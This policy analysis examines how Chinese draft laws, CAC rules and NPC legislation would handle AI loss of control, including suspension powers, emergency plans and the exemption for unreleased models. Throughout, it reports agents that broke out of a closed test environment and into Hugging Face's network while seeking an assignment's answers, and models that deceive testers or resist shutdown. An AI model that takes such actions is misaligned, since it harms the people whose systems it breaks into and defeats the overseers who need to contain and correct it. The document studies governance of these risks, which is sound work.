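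Zhang's draft reserves its strictest rules for "critical AI". Article 50 includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models that others build on) above certain thresholds for computing power, parameter count and scale of use. The last group would cover frontier models, but the draft does not specify the thresholds. If a model had to meet all three, regulators could not treat it as critical until the public was using it, because an unreleased model has almost no users.

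Providers of critical AI would have to register within seven working days of an official notice, but would need a licence only where another law or regulation required one. Providers and developers of critical AI would also have to assess security risks at least once a year. The draft's general list of what a risk assessment must cover includes bias, harm to the public interest and ethics review, but not whether a model deceives its testers or resists shutdown.

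Article 77 comes closer to addressing loss of control. It would require developers of artificial general intelligence to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy "through value alignment and other technical means", assess it regularly and report the results to regulators. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, and the draft defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities usable in multiple fields. Today's leading chatbots would probably qualify, so the duties could apply before superintelligence exists. But, like Krishnamoorthi's proposed AGI Safety Act, Article 77 relies on a test of alignment that doesn't yet exist.

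The Zhejiang draft grades a system on three scales, which Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute, explained to Red Star News:

| Scale | Levels | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (能) | Four, from assisting people to acting autonomously | Autonomy, access to tools, ability to run continuously and to change its digital or physical surroundings |
| Cognitive maturity (智) | Four, from basic to highly controlled | Accuracy, recognition of abnormal inputs, conditions for a human to take over, limits on behaviour |
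| Task (事) | Three, from low to high impact | Severity and likelihood of harm, number of people affected, whether the harm is reversible |

Sun argues that risk comes from a mismatch among the three, not from the machine's power. One example is a system that people's safety depends on, which can run continuously but can't reliably spot anomalies. The draft presumes that tasks involving life and health, public safety, law enforcement and several other fields are high-impact. It bans some applications regardless of their grade. Developers would have to assess a particular version for a particular use, and repeat the assessment when either changed.

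This approach should catch agents that have more freedom than their reliability justifies. Its weakness is that the third scale grades the task people assign, while a system that escapes control is doing something else. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to an assignment, which sounds low-impact. To recognise the risk, assessors would have had to notice beforehand that the models did not respect limits on their behaviour. Sun acknowledges that the method for testing cognitive maturity still needs much more detail.

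*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* that sets out the same theory, does mention loss of control (失控). It describes a longer-term worry that AI could weaken human autonomy or even come to dominate people. But it treats this worry as part of a growing public anxiety about AI, and warns against letting "risk anxiety" dominate regulation.

### Could anyone stop a model?

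Under Article 56 of Zhang's draft, developers and providers of critical AI would need an emergency plan. If a security incident occurred, they would have to activate the plan immediately and report the incident promptly. They "may" interrupt the system's operation when necessary, but would have to resume it promptly once the risk had gone. The article doesn't require them to shut the system down or to maintain a working off switch.

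Officials could order a company to suspend business, but only as a penalty for a serious violation. They could also fine it up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A developer that followed the rules and still lost control of its model might not have violated the law, so officials might be unable to order a suspension. Article 63 partly fills this gap by requiring regulators to write an emergency response plan with measures for incidents of different severity, but the draft doesn't specify those measures.

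A clause on computing infrastructure might be more useful. It would let the authorities appoint another operator for a data centre if serious risks arose there or its operator could no longer run it. Zhang and colleagues wrote this clause to keep data centres running, but a new operator acting for the government could presumably also switch off a model there.

The drafts differ on who would supervise AI. The Model Law would create a dedicated regulator, which version 1.0 called the National AI Office. Zhang's draft leaves existing departments to supervise AI in their own fields, under a national coordination mechanism. That may work well for medical or financial AI, where a ministry already knows the field. It is riskier if a general-purpose model escapes, because officials might first have to settle which department is responsible.

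Version 3.0 of the Model Law adds protection for whistleblowers, including people who report major potential harms or the deliberate distortion of a safety assessment. AI Safety in China calls this the version's most notable governance improvement. The protection could matter a great deal for loss of control, because a developer's staff may be the only people who know that a model ignored instructions during testing.

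### The exemption for open-source models

Article 95 of Zhang's draft excludes free and open-source AI from the whole law. Many leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-source, so the duties on alignment and emergency planning might not apply to them. Open-source models are also the hardest to stop, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

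The same article excludes scientific research on AI. A company could argue that this exclusion covers tests of unreleased models, the kind of testing that led to the break-ins of summer 2026.

Zhang later proposed a much narrower exemption. In a May 2025 essay, which AI Safety in China summarises, she and He Jiaxin argued that open-source developers should be exempt from certain duties, such as registering their algorithms. To qualify, a model would have to be non-profit and contain no backdoors or deceptive behaviour. Its developer would have to publish a risk assessment and other material alongside the weights, and fix vulnerabilities that users report. Companies that make money from their open models might get no exemption. AI Safety in China doubts that developers can yet meet some of the conditions, such as monitoring how people use a model after downloading it.

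Version 3.0 of the Model Law would also support open-source AI by letting developers train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless the material's creators opted out.

### Zhou Hui's "safety valve"

In a 2025 academic journal essay, Zhou mainly argues that China should urgently pass a comprehensive AI law. According to AI Safety in China's summary, he argues that the country's existing mix of broad principles, sector rules and low-level regulations is poorly coordinated and leaves it unclear who has authority. He rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, because AI's risks affect whole systems and need early action. He also thinks China needs its own law to influence global rules.

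Zhou cites warnings from leading AI scientists that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He concludes that the State Council should have a "safety valve", which would be explicit legal authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Strict criteria would govern its use to prevent abuse.

Because the power would extend to development, officials could act while a model was still inside the company. The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would give the commerce secretary a similar power. But if the criteria were so strict that they required proof of imminent catastrophe, officials might be unable to act until it was too late. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a Chinese technology site's commentary on the American kill-switch bill, also points out that switching off a model doesn't recall instructions it has already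 sent to other systems.

Zhou's premise about extreme risk can be challenged. In November 2025 CAICT, Cheng Ying's employer, ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened the case for that judgment, though none of them involved a superintelligence. A suspension power would impose little burden while unused, so Zhou needs to show only that catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely, and that the criteria would prevent misuse.

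Zhou acknowledges that Chinese jurists disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute, is among those who would wait. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi argues that the right time depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how current rules work in practice.

Their disagreement is partly about whether lawmakers can learn from mistakes. Lawmakers can watch copyright disputes for several years and then write a better rule, but they might not get a second chance with an uncontrollable system. Still, Zhi's caution about a comprehensive law doesn't rule out a short law that covers only emergencies, since he and other gradualists favour small, targeted measures. Zhou treats the safety valve as a further step after the comprehensive law, so it could be delayed by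 years.

### What deputies can do

Members of the NPC have also called for AI legislation. 钟 (2026) reports in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* that Li Shiliang, a deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, proposed at the 2026 session that China advance such legislation steadily. Li wants China to keep gaining experience in governing AI and to hold those who develop and control AI more strictly liable for abuses. The article opens with OpenAI's decision in August to slow the scaling of its models because of growing risk, but the cases it discusses mainly concern training data, labelling and liability for model outputs.

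The form of a deputy's submission determines where it goes. A single deputy can file a suggestion (建议), which the NPC's staff pass to the responsible agency. The agency must reply within three months, or six for a complicated matter, but it doesn't have to do what the deputy asks. Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets at the same time as the NPC, can file proposals (提案). These also go to the relevant agencies for a reply and cannot become bills.

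A formal motion (议案) carries more weight. It needs the support of at least 30 deputies or a whole delegation, usually the deputies from one province. The presidium that runs the annual session can put the motion on the agenda, but normally refers it to one of the NPC's special committees. The special committee studies the motion, consults the ministries concerned and reports to the Standing Committee, usually later that year. The special committee may recommend including the proposal in a legislative plan, or find that existing work already covers the request.

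A motion that only asked for an AI law would probably change little, because AI legislation is already in the Standing Committee's plan as a preparatory project. Deputies could achieve more by attaching specific text, such as Zhou's provision for a suspension power. The committee would then have to give its view of that provision in an official report, even if it recommended against adopting it.

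## Why do China's AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration?

China's legislature has not finished an AI law, so a Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot answers mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an agency that began by policing websites. Since 2022 the CAC has issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots, AI labels and AI companions, often jointly with ministries. Most of these rules apply only to services that the public can use, so they may not cover a dangerous model that its developer is still testing.

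### One office, two names

The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission. It started in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a unit of the State Council's information office with orders to clean up online content. In 2014 the Party merged it with the staff of a new leading group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping. The leading group became a central commission in 2018. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) cites a 2018 State Council notice that describes the CAC as a single institution with two nameplates and lists it under the Party's Central Committee. The CAC's director has also served as a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*.

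This position gives the CAC more weight than an ordinary ministry. In an interview for *In a League of Its Own* (Kuo 2023), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University points out that the commission brings together the heads of all the important Party and state bodies, and that the CAC houses the commission's secretariat.

The CAC gained its legal powers in stages. In August 2014 the State Council put it in charge of managing online content nationwide and enforcing the rules, in a one-sentence order translated in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014). The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 made it responsible for coordinating cybersecurity across agencies. In 2021 the Data Security Law added online data security to its responsibilities, and the Personal Information Protection Law added protecting personal data.

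The CAC's AI rules rest mostly on these three laws. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, note that because China has no AI statute, the rule on AI companions had to be based on other laws. Such a rule can go only as far as those laws allow, and they mainly cover networks and data.

In 2022, DigiChina also questioned whether the CAC's rules count as departmental rules at all, since the laws mention the CAC separately from the State Council's departments. This doubt matters less when ministries also sign a rule, as four State Council bodies did with the companion rule. It is also unclear whether a company can sue the central CAC.

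The CAC's treatment of DiDi, a ride-hailing company, shows how far the agency can go without clear legal authority. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, stopped the company from registering new users, and soon ordered app stores to remove its apps. About a week after opening the review, it published a draft rule requiring such reviews before some foreign listings. A year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion under the three laws and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

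### The rules, 2022 to 2026

The table draws on Legal 500, Han Kun's overview of China's AI rules (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| Subject | Date | Scope | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to select, rank or push content | File the algorithm and assess security if the service can sway public opinion; let users turn off personalisation; no unreasonable price discrimination |
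| Deep synthesis | In force January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video, and their technical suppliers | Verify users' real names; manage content and training data; identify synthetic content |
| Generative AI | In force August 2023 | Generative services offered to the public in China, including by foreign providers | Use lawful training data; prevent unlawful content; handle complaints; complete any required filing before launch |
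| Labelling | In force September 2025 | AI-generated content and the platforms that distribute it | Add visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms check for them |
| Humanlike companions | In force July 2026 | Services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction | Prevent dependence; help users in crisis; no virtual partners or relatives for minors; assess safety |
| Agents | Issued May 2026 | AI systems that perceive, decide and act with some autonomy | Policy guidance, with filing, testing and recalls planned for sensitive sectors |

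The CAC has also consulted on a draft rule for digital virtual humans, such as AI presenters. Each rule mostly adds to the earlier ones. As Latham & Watkins explain, the provider of an AI companion must still file its algorithm under the 2022 rule, label content and verify users under the deep synthesis rule, and meet the generative AI rule's requirements on training data.

The CAC has issued guidance on agents but no binding rules. It published this guidance, the "implementation opinions", on 8 May 2026 with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level. The opinions call for clearly distinguishing decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with permission, and those it may make alone. The user should keep the final say even over decisions the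 agent makes alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where companies may use agents. For office work and entertainment, the opinions rely mainly on companies assessing themselves.

Loss of control appears in the opinions, though not prominently. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* lists "loss of operational control" among the risks that better security should guard against. A CAC official explaining the document to reporters named 行为失控, or behavioural loss of control, alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, according to Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The official was talking about systems with high autonomy and extensive permissions, so this remark is fairly strong evidence that the agency had uncontrollable AI in mind.

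The same word is weaker evidence in the December 2025 draft of the companion rule, which called for supervision to prevent 滥用失控 ("abuse and loss of control"). That rule concerns emotional attachment, so the phrase probably referred to services getting out of hand. The corresponding article of the final rule omits it.

### How a chatbot gets to market

Companies must file with the regulator if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning that the services could shape what many people think or do. A popular chatbot such as ByteDance's Doubao would almost certainly qualify. Its provider must give the regulator information about the service and, where required, assess its security before launch. Filing is formally different from licensing, but the difference may be small in practice for a company that can't launch until it has filed.

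Providers largely carry out the assessment themselves, following detailed instructions from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260's standard on basic security requirements, which took effect in November 2025, lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks in particular fields. Providers filter training data for these risks, test the model against numerical benchmarks, and monitor prompts and answers. A related standard calls for at least 200 fine-tuning data points for each risk.

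These standards are officially only recommended. But a provider has to submit material such as its keyword libraries and evaluation datasets when it registers, so AI Safety in China describes the standards as requirements in practice. A company that ignored them would break no law, but it would have to persuade the regulator that its own tests were good enough before it could release its product.

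Doubao also offered personalised agents, which some users valued for long-term companionship. From 15 July 2026 the companion rule required a separate assessment for any service offering continuing emotional interaction. A provider must submit a report to the provincial CAC office when it launches such a service or adds such a feature, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The report covers matters such as training data, users in crisis, time spent on the service, and protection of children and older people. The provincial office reviews reports every year and can inspect the company in person. App stores must check that the provider has completed its assessments and filings, and refuse to list the app if it has broken the rules.

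ByteDance announced that it would close Doubao's agent feature on 15 July, and Alibaba's Qwen planned to do the same. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao cited "product adjustment", while an industry observer suggested that both compliance and weak commercial prospects played a part. The closure fell on the day the rule took effect, so the rule probably contributed, which would mean the CAC changed two major products without fining anyone.

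However, neither the five groups of risks nor the companion assessment specifically covers the possibility that a model might evade its operator's control. Earlier, in February 2024, TC260 had published a technical document in which, according to Ng, it told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks including deception, self-replication and self-modification. The document gave no concrete tests for these risks. The draft standard that followed in May omitted the reference, and AI Safety in China reports that the final version did too.

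### Why an agency and not the legislature?

The CAC itself gives speed as the reason. In June 2026 its legal bureau defended the companion rule as part of a "small, fast, and flexible" approach, according to Trivium China's *CAC pursues "small, fast, flexible" approach to AI regulation* (2026). The CAC published a draft of the rule on 27 December 2025, took comments until 25 January and issued the final version on 10 April, about 15 weeks after the draft. A law usually takes longer than that to get from first reading to passage, and drafting it beforehand can take years.

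The CAC also dropped a draft requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version only requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and reach a guardian or emergency contact, because they would have struggled to provide human staff at scale. The CAC tightened the protections for children at the same time.

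The ease of revising rules is less clearly an advantage once they are in force. The CAC has mostly added new rules and left the old ones in place, so a company may have to comply with four rules at once. A legislature could have much of the same flexibility if it passed one law and let agencies fill in the details.

The CAC's history of content control is a better explanation than speed for why it, and not the industry or science ministry, writes most of the rules. When recommendation algorithms and deepfakes became a political concern, the CAC already had enforcement staff, relationships with the platforms and authority over online content. It then reused the same tools. The companion rule, for example, directs providers to the filing system set up in 2022.

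This history also shapes what the CAC looks for. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Graylin found the authorities much less focused on catastrophic misuse or on AI escaping human control.

Ng argued in 2024 that officials could use the same tools against other dangers, for instance by adding tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons to the self-assessment. That still seems right, since the filing system gives the CAC a checkpoint before public launch that American regulators lack. But the 2025 standards did not extend the tools to those dangers. The agency's focus may now be changing, according to a September 2026 brief from AI Safety in China, *China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control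 and AIxBio risks*.

Supporters of the agency route also say that regulators should learn before they legislate. Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, notes in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that the wider effects of something new may take about ten years to appear. Yao favours "moving fast in small steps". China Daily similarly presents the rules as building on one another towards a higher-level legal framework.

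Labelling is an example of this kind of learning. From 2023, the deep synthesis rule required providers to identify synthetic content, and by 2025 the CAC had a uniform system of visible labels and hidden metadata, backed by a mandatory technical standard. But regulators learn mainly about what they ask companies to report. They can learn a great deal from the filings about keyword filters and training data, but very little about whether unreleased models deceive their testers, so ten more years of the same filings would give the legislature little basis for a law on loss of control.

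China's AI rules may also come from the CAC because this avoids a contest among ministries. Quartz's *How did China's top internet regulator become so powerful* describes an earlier period when several agencies competed to control the internet. A comprehensive AI law would have to settle which agency supervises AI, and the scholars' drafts differ on this. The CAC can avoid the question by writing a narrow rule and inviting the relevant ministries to sign it.

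This is plausible, but no official is known to have given it as a reason, and it has worked only partly. Duan and colleagues (2026), also of Han Kun, list four major AI measures that different parts of the government issued within a few weeks in spring 2026: the companion rule, the draft on virtual humans, the industry ministry's standards system for humanoid robots, and an ethics-review regime from ten agencies. The ministries still compete, or at least overlap, though the CAC's Party rank probably helps it coordinate them.

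The slow pace of lawmaking is the weakest of the explanations. Work on China's AI law has been slow, but the NPC Standing Committee can pass an urgent or narrow bill after one reading. It has not done so for AI because the Party has not asked it to, and the CAC's rules may be one reason the Party has felt no urgency. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that the conditions for a unified law were "not ripe" and that a systematic one was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

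China's AI rules come from the CAC mostly because of content control and speed. The CAC was already regulating the platforms when AI became a concern, and it could issue rules faster than the legislature could pass a law. Learning before legislating is a reasonable defence of the result, but it is harder to show that this was the original motive.

### What this route costs

Departmental rules are most clearly limited in the penalties they can set. They can't create crimes, and their fines are small. The companion rule applies the penalties in existing laws where there are any. Otherwise, officials can issue a warning, order the provider to fix the problem and suspend new registrations. For a serious violation or a refusal to comply, they can order the provider to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if the violation endangers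 people's lives or health and causes harm.

DiDi's fine, which rested on statutes, was roughly 40,000 times as large. The rule's own fines hardly matter to a company like ByteDance. The real threat is an order to stop the service, which is effective against a popular app but does much less to deter a developer with no public service to lose.

The CAC's AI rules also barely cover development. The generative AI rule excludes research and development that the public can't access. Latham & Watkins thinks the companion rule probably excludes internal use and research too, because neither is a service to the public. A few duties do cover development, such as those on training data, but they apply to companies that offer or plan to offer a public service.

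The main rules on research come from the industry ministry and nine other bodies, which finalised the ethics-review measures in spring 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Trivium China's *New AI ethics review rules include "high-risk" activity list* (2026) describes the measures as a formal framework for the ethical risks of research and development. Outside experts must also review some projects, including those that involve highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. The measures apply to research that the CAC's rules don't cover, but they split responsibility for the same model. The industry ministry and its partners oversee the ethics of the research, and the CAC becomes involved when the developer wants to offer the model to the public.

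Agents are becoming another area of overlap. The CAC led the May opinions, but in November China News Service (2026) reported that the industry ministry would tighten controls on connecting agent devices to telecommunications networks. Two days earlier, CAICT, the ministry's think tank, led 20 organisations in launching a voluntary pact on agents. The pact's members include Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). It covers security, internal oversight, connecting different companies' agents and spreading the use of agents in industry.

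Narrow rules can also be unclear about what they cover. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, find that the companion rule doesn't define its main concepts well or make clear which companies it regulates. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The distinction would matter if, for example, one company trained a model and another built a companion app on it, since the app's maker might be unable to correct a fault in the model.

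### A dangerous model that nobody has released

A Chinese developer testing powerful agents with no public users, as OpenAI was before the attack on Hugging Face, would have nothing to file because it was not launching a service. The generative AI rule would not apply. The agents opinions call for safety and control throughout research, deployment and sale, but they are guidance and would give the CAC little to enforce.

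The ethics-review measures are the most likely to apply. The developer's committee would have to consider the project before it began, and might ask how the company planned to contain the agents. But the committee belongs to the developer, and a hacking test in a laboratory may not count as a safety-critical setting that needs outside experts. This early review could also miss abilities that appear only during training.

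If the agents then broke into another company's network, the CAC could probably treat the attack as a cybersecurity matter and demand that the developer stop. Its legal authority to halt the model itself might be doubtful, but the DiDi case suggests that such doubts would not delay the CAC for long. A Chinese developer is also much less likely than an American one to fight the order in court. In practice, Chinese officials may have more power to stop an unreleased model than their AI rules give them.

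Regulators would first have to find out what the model had done. If it broke into someone else's systems, that might trigger general duties to report cybersecurity incidents, and the victim might complain. But if the model only deceived its testers or resisted a shutdown inside the company, none of the CAC's AI rules would clearly require a report. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would at least require regular reports on risks from internal use.

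Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about runaway agents unrealistic, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. These precautions are sensible, but the argument depends on developers setting the limits correctly and checking that they hold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in a closed environment.

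The companies' attitude to safety makes the gap in the rules more serious. Graylin found that China's leading developers generally treat safety as compliance, not as a research priority of their own, and already find the rules burdensome. If that is right, many developers will test for self-replication or deception only when a regulator requires it. But Graylin also reports growing interest in loss of control at some Chinese safety institutions.

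The CAC could require results from CAICT's safety benchmark as part of the filing without waiting for a new law. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT released a new version of the benchmark, which tests for deception and loss of control, in February 2026. At the end of June, a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for better testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) described this as a sign that Beijing was preparing to control model releases.

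Mandatory tests before release would be an improvement, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. But they would have come too late for the break-ins of summer 2026, as would the power to block releases in the US Senate leaders' draft. Regulators would also need containment and reporting rules that apply while a model is still inside the company.

### Raising the rules to law

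Several Chinese jurists see the agency rules as a step toward legislation. Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin want the registration and assessment rules to become law eventually. In their China Daily interview, they also call for "clear safety red lines", with room for experiments and innovation, and for a clearer division of responsibility among developers, service providers and users.

In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page draft "AI Basic Law", less than half the length of the early drafts by Zhou Hui's and Zhang Linghan's groups. It sets out principles and broad categories of risk, and leaves the details to departmental rules and other lower-level instruments. The lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for separate statutes alongside it on risk, innovation and the public sector. Under this model, the CAC could keep writing narrow rules quickly, but on a firmer legal basis.

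A statute could allow larger fines and criminal penalties, settle which agency is in charge, and give companies a clearer right to challenge that agency's decisions. These changes would strengthen the present system, but mostly for the services it already covers. If the legislature copied the CAC's rules into law unchanged, it would also copy the exemption for unreleased models. To deal with loss of control, it would have to extend the duties to development and internal use, where the CAC has the least experience.

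## What has the National People's Congress passed on AI?

The NPC has enacted one article on AI governance, which it added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. It has also approved a five-year plan that covers AI safety at some length, and its Standing Committee has ratified the agreement founding an international AI organisation. None of these requires a developer to keep a model under control. The most detailed rules on controlling AI that have reached the legislature are about driverless cars, and the Standing Committee had not passed them by the end of its November 2026 session.

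### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 sets security duties for companies that run networks. The CAC first consulted the public on amending it in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and again in spring 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025). The amendment mainly dealt with penalties and consistency with newer data laws.

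The amendment did not originally include the AI article. The Standing Committee gave the draft its first reading in September 2025, and the public sent in 162 comments, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). A committee report, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, records that some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public wanted the law to respond to the rapid development of AI. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee therefore added the article before the second reading on 24 October. The Standing Committee passed the amendment on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

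Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, promotes the building of training data resources and computing power, and improves ethical norms. The rest of the article's first paragraph changed slightly in the four days before the vote:

| Subject | Second-reading draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Strengthen safety risk monitoring and assessment; "innovate and strengthen" AI safety supervision (创新并加强人工智能安全监管) | Strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision (加强风险监测评估和安全监管) |
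| Development | Promote the healthy development of AI | Promote the application and healthy development of AI |

The Chinese wording of the draft comes from CCTV News, and that of the final law from People's Daily. The changes slightly favour industry, since lawmakers dropped the promise of new forms of supervision and added the goal of getting AI into use, though they may only be editing.

A second paragraph supports using AI to improve cybersecurity.

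#### Why the article binds no developer

Changhao Wei (2025), in *October 2025*, calls Article 20 the first statutory provision on AI governance. But it lists only things "the state" will do, so it imposes no obligations on companies. None of the penalty clauses that the amendment rewrote refers to it. Wang Xiang, a spokesperson for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, described it before the vote as a provision of principle (原则性规定).

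The AI article's position in the law supports the same reading. IP Helpdesk's *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025) lists the law's seven chapters, which include one on the security of network operations and another on monitoring and emergency response. Lawmakers instead put the AI article in the chapter on support and promotion, which the newsletter AI Safety in China describes as an outline of general actions by the state. The newsletter concludes that the article is mainly a policy signal, creates no binding obligations for developers and does not directly address specific risks, even the use of AI for cyberattacks.

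The article may still help regulators. Chinese agencies have had to base their AI rules on laws about networks and data, but they can now cite a law that mentions AI risk assessment and safety supervision. That would be a weak legal basis for a costly new duty, such as keeping a working off switch, though better than none.

#### The new penalties

For loss of control, the amendment's penalties may matter more than its AI article. Under the old law, an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties could be fined at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) puts the new maximum at 2 million yuan for ordinary operators and 10 million for operators of critical infrastructure. In Geopolitechs' translation, however, either kind of operator can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the failure has especially severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure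 losing its main functions.

An AI developer would probably count as a network operator. If its model escaped through poor security and knocked out part of a power grid, the developer could face a fine 100 times the old limit. That is still only about $1.4 million, and the fine would be for the poor security, not the loss of control. If a developer had good network security but its model deceived its testers, the developer might not have broken this law.

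The amendment also extends the law to any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. Previously, the only foreign activities it covered were attacks on China's critical infrastructure that had grave consequences. The authorities can now freeze the assets of those responsible for any such activity if the consequences are serious. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could use the law against the developer. But the law applies to those who "engage in" such activities, so the developer could argue, much as it could under the American hacking statute, that its model acted unprompted.

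### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The full NPC approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The plan directs the work of ministries and local governments and influences their budgets, but it is not a statute and sets no penalties for companies. The previous plan referred only briefly to AI safety technology. The new one mentions AI 30 times, by AI Safety in China's count, and covers safety in several sections.

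The plan calls for managing risk over the whole AI lifecycle, with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in words close to those Xi Jinping used at a Politburo study session in 2025. In principle, the lifecycle includes the period before release, which most of the CAC's rules leave out. The plan also calls for strengthening two existing tools, algorithm registration and security assessments. Ministries could fully comply with the plan by improving those tools, without ever inspecting a developer's laboratory.

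The plan also calls for "exploring pathways" towards AGI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, this is the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a 2023 Politburo session. The newsletter interprets the phrase as cautious because it doesn't commit China to a date or a single technical route.

The plan's only concrete examples of AI risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It does not mention loss of control. AI Safety in China considers general language sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but the drafters did choose some specific examples, and all of them are problems that Chinese regulators already handle. None is specific to AGI, although exploring AGI is one of the plan's goals.

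People at the March meetings did raise the subject. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and belongs to the advisory body that meets alongside the NPC, warned that AI could escape human control as it gained "superhuman" abilities and more permissions. Li Lecheng, then the industry minister, said that AI must remain under people's control. The NPC approved the plan before Xi named loss of control as a risk in July and before American developers disclosed their models' break-ins. A plan written in the autumn might have been different.

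"Emergency response" is open to broad interpretation until an agency defines it. The closest thing to a definition is a practice guideline on AI emergencies that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued in September 2025. It covers harmful content, data security incidents such as leaks, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Its most serious grade of emergency includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A company's response may include suspending the service. AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control in the guideline.

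TC260 would not have to wait for the legislature to add a category for models that evade their operators. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in March that several departments run a joint emergency mechanism for AI, with regular drills. A drill could test whether engineers can stop a model that resists, a scenario the present guideline leaves out.

### The votes of 6 November 2026

Two of the Standing Committee's votes on 6 November seemed relevant to uncontrollable AI, judging by their titles in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). One ratified the agreement on establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. The other amended 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law.

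#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the organisation in July 2025 and will host it. Xi announced its creation a year later at the Shanghai conference where he spoke of loss of control. China's representative signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, and the Standing Committee ratified it less than four months later in a one-sentence decision. Xinhua reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify and that 38 countries were founding members.

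The organisation could eventually work on loss of control. In 2025 Xi described its purpose as cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A shared standard for containing models under test would fit the last two. Guo, however, emphasised practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, so that all could share in AI's benefits. Neither Guo's reported remarks nor the decision mentions uncontrollable AI. Ratification commits the Chinese state to the agreement, but a Chinese developer would be affected only if China turned the organisation's standards into domestic rules.

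#### The Emergency Response Law

The amended Emergency Response Law does not provide the emergency response to AI risks that the Five-Year Plan calls for. The decision changes a single phrase in Article 29, replacing government departments "at or above the county level" with departments "at or above the provincial level". The word for AI (人工智能) appears nowhere in the changes to the 15 laws.

The amendments tidy up existing laws. A parallel State Council decision, issued the day before the amendments, explains that the cabinet was revising its own regulations to relieve local officials of unnecessary planning work. The cabinet was also bringing them into line with newer laws, including the Ecological and Environmental Code, which the full NPC adopted on 12 March (Wei, 2026, *NPC 2026*). Most of the changes to the 15 laws serve one of these two purposes.

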